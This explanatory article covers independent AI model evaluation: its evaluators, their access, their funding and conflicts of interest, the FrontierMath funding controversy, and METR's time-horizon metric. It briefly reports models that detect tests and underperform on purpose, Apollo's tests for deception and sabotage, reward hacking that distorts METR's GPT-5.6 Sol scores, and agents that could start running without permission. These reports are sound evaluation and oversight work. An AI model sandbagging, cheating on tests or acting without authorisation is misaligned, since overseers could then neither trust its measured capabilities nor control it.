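# Third-party evaluation of AI models as a public good: how the pace of progress is communicated to policymakers

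## What is third-party evaluation of AI models, and who does it?

In third-party evaluation of AI models, an organisation that neither built nor sells an AI system tests it or reviews the developer's evidence about it. Several of the best-known evaluators were founded in 2022 and 2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude reached the public. They publish much of what they find, partly so that legislators, officials and voters can judge how capable the technology is and how fast it is changing.

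An AI model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and other data. The company doesn't program the model's abilities directly, so even it has to test the model to learn what it can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, explained in its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* how it picks systems to test. It looks for models likely to match or beat the current best, based partly on the amount of computation used to train them. AISI admits that this rule could miss a dangerous system.

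An evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments. Its questions are hard enough that expert virologists, working in their own specialities with internet access, scored 22.1% on average, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

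Question-and-answer benchmarks do not closely resemble real use, so evaluators also use other methods. In an agent evaluation, they give the model tools and supporting software (a "scaffold") and leave it to work through a long task alone, such as breaking into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours or days probing what the model will help with and whether its safeguards hold. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. UK AISI estimated that a round of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including reporting, while red teaming and human studies can take several weeks. It therefore planned to start with automated tests and move to the slower methods when a result looked worrying or odd.

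A low score on any of these may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. "Elicitation" is the evaluators' term for bringing out a model's abilities, which they do by rewording instructions, adding tools, training the model further on similar tasks or removing its safeguards. In 2024 AISI thought it was still a long way from being able to claim that its tests showed the most a determined user might get from a model. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a republished New York Times profile, reports that some models can now recognise a test and that some have proved capable of underperforming on purpose, which makes low scores even harder to interpret.

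### Capability, risk and certification

People use "evaluation" to mean three activities that require different evidence. Measuring capability means finding out which tasks a model can complete. Assessing risk means estimating how likely the model is to cause harm, given who will use it, what safeguards are in place and what else would have to go wrong. Certifying a model means stating with some confidence that it is safe.

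The virology benchmark shows how much capability and risk can differ. A model that outscores virologists has demonstrated knowledge that is useful in a laboratory. Whether it would help a novice make a weapon also depends on the novice's manual skill, the supply of materials and whether the model answers or refuses, none of which the benchmark measures. To assess risk, UK AISI maps how a particular capability could lead to a particular harm, then designs tests around that path. Tests of the risk from inexperienced attackers, for example, should use prompts that an inexperienced person would write. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a poor result in one area gives little reassurance about the rest.

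UK AISI has declined to certify models. It judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to give confident assurances of safety, and it stated in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. Headlines can easily obscure this. When a company announces only that a government institute tested its model before release, the public doesn't learn the result.

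The closest thing to an audit is probably a review of a developer's own risk report. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done several for Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is based on Anthropic's internal research tests, its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and a survey of how its employees use the models. METR's staff judged, among other things, whether this evidence was adequate to support the claims. Such a review assesses a developer's argument about risk, which falls well short of certification.

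### Who does the testing

Developers are the first to test their own models, and they do the most testing. A December 2024 Mint article, *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, describes a member of Anthropic's in-house team launching a thousand copies of a program, each instructed to hack a simulated target. This was a small part of the thousands of tests the team ran on one model. No outsider could easily match that volume or the team's familiarity with the system.

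A developer can also hire a contractor, which counts as a third party under the definition above. The contractor brings outside skill, but the developer sets the task and may control the result. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes one such contract, which can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

An independent body chooses its own questions and decides what to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists what Anthropic wants from such a body: deep expertise, no shares in the company, no financial or operational dependence on it, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Meeting all of these requirements at once is hard. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October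 2026 that SecureBio, though a nonprofit, belongs to a tier of evaluators who need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Outsiders can see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so developers choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

Governments have access to secret intelligence, which nonprofits lack, about who might misuse a model and how, but this means they cannot publish everything. The two main government testing bodies are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" and changed their names in 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading American closed models (those whose files the developer does not release) in cyber capability.

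Outside government, the field is small and the organisations in it do rather different things:

- **Research organisations, most of them nonprofits.** METR studies AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Epoch AI runs benchmarks, collects other people's results and studies trends across the industry. Apollo Research, a British group, looks for deception. For its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, it tested for strategic deception and sabotage and compared the model with earlier ones.
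- **Universities.** Stanford's AI Index is a yearly report that gathers benchmark scores, investment figures and much else, mostly from other people's work.
- **Commercial rankers.** LMArena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by the votes. Artificial Analysis runs a battery of benchmarks and lists the scores beside each model's price and speed. Both serve people who are choosing a model to use. A high rank there is a fact about quality relative to competitors, and has little to do with danger.

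### What an outsider gets to see

Anyone can test a model after its release, through a website or a paid API, or on their own machines if the developer lets people download it. This is enough for most benchmarks and for following progress from one model to the next. But testing at this stage comes too late to affect the release, and with a closed model the developer's safeguards stay on.

Early access lets evaluators work before release, usually on a "checkpoint", a version of the model saved during training. OpenAI has arranged this since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and for GPT-5 it brought in outside teams to examine autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The usefulness of early access depends on what evaluators are given. The evaluators of GPT-4 received several early versions that they could not train further, and they never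 received the final one, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. AISI has since asked developers for a version of the model with its refusals removed, the ability to train it further, and regular conversations with the company's testers.

Evaluators sometimes receive information about a model as well as access to it. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they thought it was progressing. METR could disclose a company's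 private information only with that company's approval.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and brought six METR employees into its offices, with company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. Reuters reported that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. OpenAI followed in November with an agreement with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things they may see, depending on the assessment. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read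 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangement to deepen.

Outside evaluators still rarely work inside the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators usually have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their findings less rigorous. They also point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that outsiders tested a model unless they also know what access the testers had.

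### How METR began

METR has passed through most of these levels. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The team, then called ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 and Claude before their release. METR's *Updates* dates the announcement that it would become independent to 19 September 2023 and the new name to 4 December. This is why some accounts give 2022 as the founding year and others 2023.

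Barnes's team was wary of the credit it received for the early tests. METR later wrote that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, in which it had no right to share its findings with outsiders, nobody formally expected those findings to affect the release, and it had too little access for a proper evaluation. Its priority was to develop methods that others, including governments, could use.

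METR's original purpose, according to the New York Times profile, was to provide credible outside evaluations so that the public and policymakers could understand the pace of progress. METR now describes its work more broadly, saying that it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It says it thinks this could happen and that the world needs early warning. Its researchers told the Times that they were not rooting for any particular outcome. That may well be true, but they chose the subject because they think it is dangerous, which is relevant when judging their choice of questions.

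### Level, pace and the company's word

Policymakers need to know both how capable AI models are now and how quickly those capabilities are changing. The current level helps them judge whether today's rules and defences are adequate, and the rate of change helps them judge how long they will stay so.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Policymakers need to know both its current level and how fast it is growing. The Star reported in April 2026 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the longer record, and every three to four months recently. Suppose a law takes two years to get from first draft to enforcement. In that time, the time horizon grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles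 every four. Legislators would start from the same level in both cases, but in the second their law would be badly out of date by the time it was enforced. The level matters too, because fast growth from a low level may not call for action. GPT-2, in 2019, managed tasks that take a person about two seconds, and several doublings from there still gave governments no reason to act. For this reason, UK AISI wants to repeat tests over time and to use tests that show how close a model is to a dangerous threshold before it crosses it. Such tests could, for example, give partial credit for unfinished attempts.

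AI companies have the best data on their models, but they also have an interest in how progress and risk are reported. A company benefits from appearing to make rapid progress when it is raising money, and from making risks appear manageable when it is dealing with a regulator. It also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, told Mint that without hard constraints it is easy to "do motivated reasoning" and cut testing a little short to keep up with competitors.

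Even a company acting in good faith can misjudge how much AI is speeding up its work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, software developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. The tools have since improved, and by early 2026 METR estimated that they sped developers up by about 20%. The 2025 result is still a reason to doubt any company that measures its own acceleration by asking staff how much faster they feel. In October 2026 METR independently assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

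Outside evaluators are at a disadvantage because they know less than the people they are checking. According to Clubic, Anthropic defends its arrangement with METR by comparing it to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any observer. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One major difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR's six employees are inside Anthropic at its invitation.

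## Why is it called a public good, and who pays for it?

Donors cover nearly all of the cost of METR's evaluations. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for checking its work, and neither do the officials who read METR's reports. This is unsurprising, because a published evaluation is close to the textbook definition of a public good, and people who benefit from public goods seldom pay for them voluntarily.

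A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning its supplier can't stop non-payers from using it. A street lamp meets both conditions, while a sandwich meets neither. "Public" doesn't mean that a government supplies the good or that the good benefits the public.

The economist Paul Samuelson, who formalised the idea in 1954, also worked out how much of such a good a society should provide. Someone buying a sandwich weighs its price against their own benefit. A whole street shares the lamp, so the right comparison is between its cost and the benefits to all the residents added together. Under the Samuelson condition, a society should keep providing more of the good until

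MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where MBᵢ is the value that person i places on one more unit, n is the number of people, and MC is the cost of producing that unit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluating a new model costs $2 million and that the result would be worth $100,000 to each of a hundred users (ministries, insurers, hospitals, newspapers). The total value is $10 million, but a user who paid for the evaluation alone would lose $1.9 million, so none will. They could each pay $20,000 and come out ahead, but each would do even better if the other 99 paid. Each therefore has a reason to pretend not to be interested. If they all do this, nobody commissions the evaluation and the group misses out on a net gain of $8 million.

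The condition also determines when to stop funding evaluations. If a second evaluation of the same model would be worth another $30,000 to each user, its total value is $3 million and it should go ahead. If a third would add only $15,000 each, or $1.5 million in total, the money is better spent elsewhere.

Free-riding doesn't always stop a good from being supplied. If one ministry had valued the first result at $3 million, it would have bought the evaluation and the others would have read it for free. But it would have paid for a second only if that was also worth $2 million to it alone, so the group could still end up with too few evaluations. In practice, much of the field works this way, with a foundation, a government or an AI company as the user that pays. Whoever pays will also tend to buy the evaluation they want, which may not be the one worth most to all the users together.

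### Which parts pass the test

Published results pass both tests, and so does free software for running evaluations, such as Hawk, a platform METR released publicly. At least one government unit has used Hawk, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Private briefings fail the second test, because the evaluator decides who hears them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to areas including its access to unreleased models, relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding. Paid advice is excludable too. Epoch AI has consulted for a research arm of the hedge fund Bridgewater and for the investment firm Sequoia. It prefers projects it can publish, but Epoch AI's *Support us* allows exceptions, such as advising governments on sensitive topics. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many people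 can share but that its supplier can keep from others.

Test sets are an unusual case because publishing them makes them less useful. One person reading a question doesn't stop others from reading it, but once the question is online it can end up in the data that companies train models on. A later model may then recall the answer instead of working it out, so the question no longer measures much. Evaluators therefore keep their best questions secret. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, originally had 350 problems, and Epoch has published only 12 of them. The scores in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) come from the private ones. The scores are public, but the test that produced them is a club good, and someone has to control access to it.

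Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems and issued a second version in June 2026, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Secret tests also don't necessarily give a more accurate picture of what users get. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI companies, customers, funders and regulators. In the simulation, switching from public to private tests moved scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further away on a few. The model is stylised and intended as a source of hypotheses.

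Evaluators' time is rivalrous, because a researcher who spends a month inside one company can't spend that month inside another, even if the results are published.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the full policy case for governments to fund the tests as a public good, on a par with the American standards agency NIST, the FDA's drug-testing apparatus and the financial audit system. The list is reasonable, but the three are funded differently. NIST relies largely on taxes, the FDA partly on fees from drug makers, and auditors on the companies they audit. Calling evaluation a public good explains why a market will supply too little of it, but doesn't settle who should pay.

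### Donors, tokens and taxes

METR first received institutional-scale funding through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. METR received about $17 million of the roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Business Standard reported in September 2026 that METR had since secured around $71 million in commitments over six months. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

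METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations. Its *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. METR's chief executive, Barnes, had earlier said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an online appeal for funds, that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

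An evaluator funded by philanthropy can be independent of the AI companies, but it depends on its donors. METR has a fairly long list of them. Epoch AI's largest donor by far is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 and has given about $47.8 million since 2022. That total is more than 95% of the donations whose amounts Epoch discloses. Epoch looks for full editorial independence when it chooses whom to work with, but it would struggle to replace a donor of that size. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so its savings grow when the industry it measures does well.

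Free computing is a less obvious kind of support. Companies charge for the use of their models by the token, a fragment of text, and a long agent test can use a huge number of them. METR gets what it calls "significant free tokens" from the developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. It counts a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can end them. An evaluator who fears losing access may avoid certain findings even if no one makes a threat. Barnes lists free access among the reasons METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

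In July 2026 Coefficient gave Epoch $600,000 specifically for computing. An evaluator with a budget like that can pay for tokens as any customer would, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. The developer may also limit what the evaluator publishes. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of how fast the company's research was accelerating.

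Taxes are the standard remedy for free-riding, because people can't opt out of them. Besides running their own institutes, governments pay some outside evaluators. UK AISI is among METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks of losing control of AI. This money comes from governments rather than the companies under test, but those governments have their own ambitions for AI, and a new minister can cut the funding. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls for laws to shield publicly funded testing from the interests of the companies whose systems are tested, but such laws wouldn't protect the testing from the government that pays for it.

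Official standing doesn't guarantee control over an evaluation either. In a 2025 joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed a test but depended on others for computing, data or funding never had more than partial independence.

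### When the developer pays: FrontierMath

There is a fair argument that AI companies, rather than charities, should pay for evaluations, since the companies create the risks and stand to gain the most. But an evaluator who depends on a company's fees needs that company to hire them again. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls evaluators paid by the developer "second-party contractors" and reserves "third party" for people without commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

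FrontierMath is the best-documented case of what can go wrong when an AI company funds a benchmark. Epoch announced it in November 2024 as a very hard test that AI companies had not seen. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, which they were told not to discuss by email. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark. The same day a new version of the FrontierMath paper appeared, with a line thanking OpenAI for its support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to that line and complained that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's support.

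Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a planned "holdout" of 50 problems for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before o3 came out.

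Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the post, saying that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but that the agreement was verbal.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the benchmark problems. Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed the o3 score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on a holdout set it was still building. Several commenters made a more interesting complaint, that a company with a good test can, without cheating, run it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever design scores best. The benchmark then helps speed up the progress it's supposed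 to measure, and competitors don't get the same help. Some contributors had apparently thought they were helping to build a warning system.

One commenter, working from Epoch's job advertisements, guessed that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that guess is right, OpenAI got ownership of a leading mathematics test for about the price of the hypothetical evaluation above, because nobody else had bought it first. Epoch now publishes a list of its paying partners, which includes Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI. Our World in Data prints a notice about OpenAI's funding and access beside its FrontierMath chart.

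### A common pot

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies keep funding assessments, but without paying the assessors directly. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels they used ($19 billion to $100 billion). An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

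They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. The comparison fits a fee-paid evaluator well. It fits METR less well because METR has no fees to lose, although it could lose access. Congress responded to Enron by restricting the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients. It also created an oversight board, funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers, but companies still pay their own auditors.

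A shared fund addresses the assessor's incentive to please a client, but the free-rider problem returns when developers decide whether to contribute. In Koivula and Tlaie's description, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members. A developer that stayed out would save its contribution and still benefit from any public trust the assessments earned the industry. The fund would be much more stable if contributions were compulsory, which only governments can arrange.

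### Do evaluators' ties weaken them in politics?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks evaluators have a political problem even where their science is sound. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an undated essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, he says that many evaluators share funders with supposedly independent policy groups. Those groups campaign for laws that rely on evaluations, which in effect means campaigning for work for their sister organisations. Opponents of regulation can easily point out these connections. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft California's AI safety bill SB 1047 while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some support because of it.

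Leicht also thinks that evaluators get rewarded for the wrong results. A report that a model *can* do something frightening attracts almost as much attention from the press and social media if the model does it 1% of the time as if it does it half the time. Developers don't necessarily mind, because a frightening model sounds powerful. Both sides therefore gain from dramatic results, and evaluators begin to look like part of the companies' publicity. If the company then releases the model and nothing terrible happens, sceptics have a reason to ignore the next warning. Leicht would split the roles, so that evaluators became ordinary commercial firms with less of a mission and governments or civil society groups decided what to order from them.

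The best reply is the evaluators' published work. 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education channel, recounts that AI tools slowed programmers down in METR's 2025 trial, although outside experts had forecast time savings of 38% to 39%. An organisation that only wanted to frighten people would be unlikely to lead with that result. METR's early 2026 review of four companies' internal AI agents reported the alarming finding that agents could plausibly start running without permission, and the reassuring one that they couldn't hide a large operation from an active investigation. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and its staff disagree about whether AI progress is good for the world. Leicht's remedy also has a weakness. Commercial evaluators need customers, and if governments don't order enough work, those customers will be AI companies, which would bring back the Andersen problem.

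This reply answers the charge of drama better than the charge of entanglement, though even on drama it's incomplete, because the programmer trial got plenty of attention for being surprising. Epoch does rely on one large donor. METR employs policy staff and prototyped an approach in which developers scale their safeguards according to measured capabilities. Many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea, which create demand for METR's kind of work. None of this shows that a METR number is wrong, and Leicht doesn't say it does. But it gives a legislator who dislikes the number an easy way to dismiss it, which publishing more careful science won't remove.

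### Matching the test to the tester

So far the choice of funder has looked like a single decision for the whole field. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, treat it as a decision to make test by test. They compare four arrangements, using "AISI" for any government AI safety or security institute:

| Who develops the evaluation | Advantages | Drawbacks |
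|---|---|---|
| An AISI alone | Secure, independent, can use classified information | Expensive; does little to build up outside evaluators |
| An AISI with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, classified information | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants from governments, foundations or AI companies | Room for experiments and replication; builds up the field | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
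| The AI company | Expert and cheap | Conflict of interest; weak outside oversight |

To choose who should build a test, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is able to, given the necessary skills, security clearances, model access and money. They then ask which of those candidates are suitable, considering speed and independence. Independence matters more as the possible harm grows. If the most capable candidate has a conflict of interest, the choice depends on whether a public body could tell if that candidate's test didn't work.

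Thurnherr and colleagues give two examples. The first is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Building the test may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they would have a government institute do it in-house. The second is a study of whether a model helps people use public information about pathogens. The study needs biologists but probably no secret information, and nobody is sure which routes to harm matter most, so they would have governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can verify.

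The scheme has no formula for weighing one criterion against another, and it relies partly on estimates of the size of each risk, which nobody has firmly established. It's still more useful than a general preference for "independent" testing. Another suggestion is that a government institute could negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. This would address the weakness in METR's position by making evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill.

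### More money than people

All these schemes need qualified people. In the summer of 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough researchers. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview from 3 August, she would like the team to be many times larger. Business Standard repeated the complaint in September, reporting that METR had around 35 employees and a top advertised salary of $503,000.

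Those figures support her claim. If METR paid all 35 people the top salary, its wage bill would be about $17.6 million a year, and the $71 million in new commitments would cover that for four years, before computing and other costs. Money used to be more of a constraint. In her earlier appeal, Barnes said fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. METR is still hiring, though evidently not as fast as its work is growing. It told its donors that it had taken on excellent researchers between March and June 2026, some from leading doctoral programmes.

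The public-good problem also affects hiring. An AI company can earn revenue from a good researcher's work and set its salary offer accordingly. METR wants many of the same people because it has to follow safety arguments that depend on fine details of how a company trained its model, but it can't charge the readers who benefit. Hiring from the companies also reintroduces conflicts of interest that the funding rules were meant to prevent. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often hold shares they can't sell for some time, and that assessors may hope for a job at the company they are assessing.

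Evaluation is worse for subjects that attract less interest. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers reported almost nothing about their models' effects on the environment, privacy and labour. One interviewee blamed a lack of research staff. Outside evaluators filled some of the gaps, but they concentrated on the best-known American and Chinese models and examined others much less.

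## How is the pace of AI progress measured?

To measure the pace of progress, evaluators need a scale that fits models from different years. A single benchmark rarely provides one, because early models fail almost everything on a hard test and later models pass almost everything on an easy one. Between those extremes, a benchmark may distinguish models for a few years or, lately, a few months. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues looked for a scale that could cover both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

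The time horizon measures AI models on a scale of human working time. A job that takes a skilled person four hours is usually harder for a model than one that takes four minutes, so the length of the jobs a model can complete is a rough guide to its ability. Others had suggested the idea before Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, turned it into a measurement.

### Timing people and testing models

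METR starts by choosing a suite of tasks, which originally had 170 from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one 56-minute task, a person writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A computer can score every task, which makes thousands of runs practical but leaves out work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

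METR then pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For the first paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow worker. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

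METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long tasks take people, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. This excludes nearly half the attempts on the two harder collections, where only 286 of 558 succeeded. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, and using that information would raise the estimated task lengths and the models' horizons.

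The people whose completion times are used to measure task length are also new to each project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a "two-hour task" might take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

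Next, METR staff connect the model to a scaffold, try it on a small development set and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it on a larger, separate test set, so that they don't tune the scaffold to the tasks that count. They run the model six times on each task, because it may pass once and fail the next time. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. For the eight-hour research problems, this was the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. In theory the thousand or so runs take a day, but breakdowns and faulty tasks usually stretch this to at least one or two weeks.

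METR checks for cheating, or "reward hacking", before it counts the passes. For example, a model might find the answer key or exploit the scoring program. Other language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to rescore them.

Those decisions can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, a newsletter essay, quotes METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's horizon was about 11 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, about 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can make a model seem less capable than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it honestly.

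### The curve and the 80% horizon

METR now has a human time and a set of passes and fails for every task. To summarise them, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from t to h. When t equals h, this number is zero, so the exponential is 1 and p is one half.

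Suppose h is 120 minutes and b is 0.6. A four-hour task is one doubling beyond the horizon, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. On a one-hour task it is about 65%. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386

log₂ h − log₂ t ≈ 1.386/0.6 ≈ 2.31

t ≈ 120/2^2.31 ≈ 24 minutes

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With a fivefold gap, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes.

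The size of the gap depends only on b, and some models have a much flatter curve. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 had improved mainly on long tasks. An older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did slightly better at the 80% level, with 32 minutes. Someone who looked only at the 50% figures would have seen a large improvement and missed that Opus 4.5 was no better for people who needed a fairly dependable assistant.

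Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for much real work. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that a model has an even chance on each task, or that it always passes half of them and always fails the rest. METR finds a mixture of the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. Running such a model again after a failure therefore helps with some tasks but not others.

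### From time horizons to a doubling time

To measure pace, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same height and exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR fits a line to the data by least squares and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

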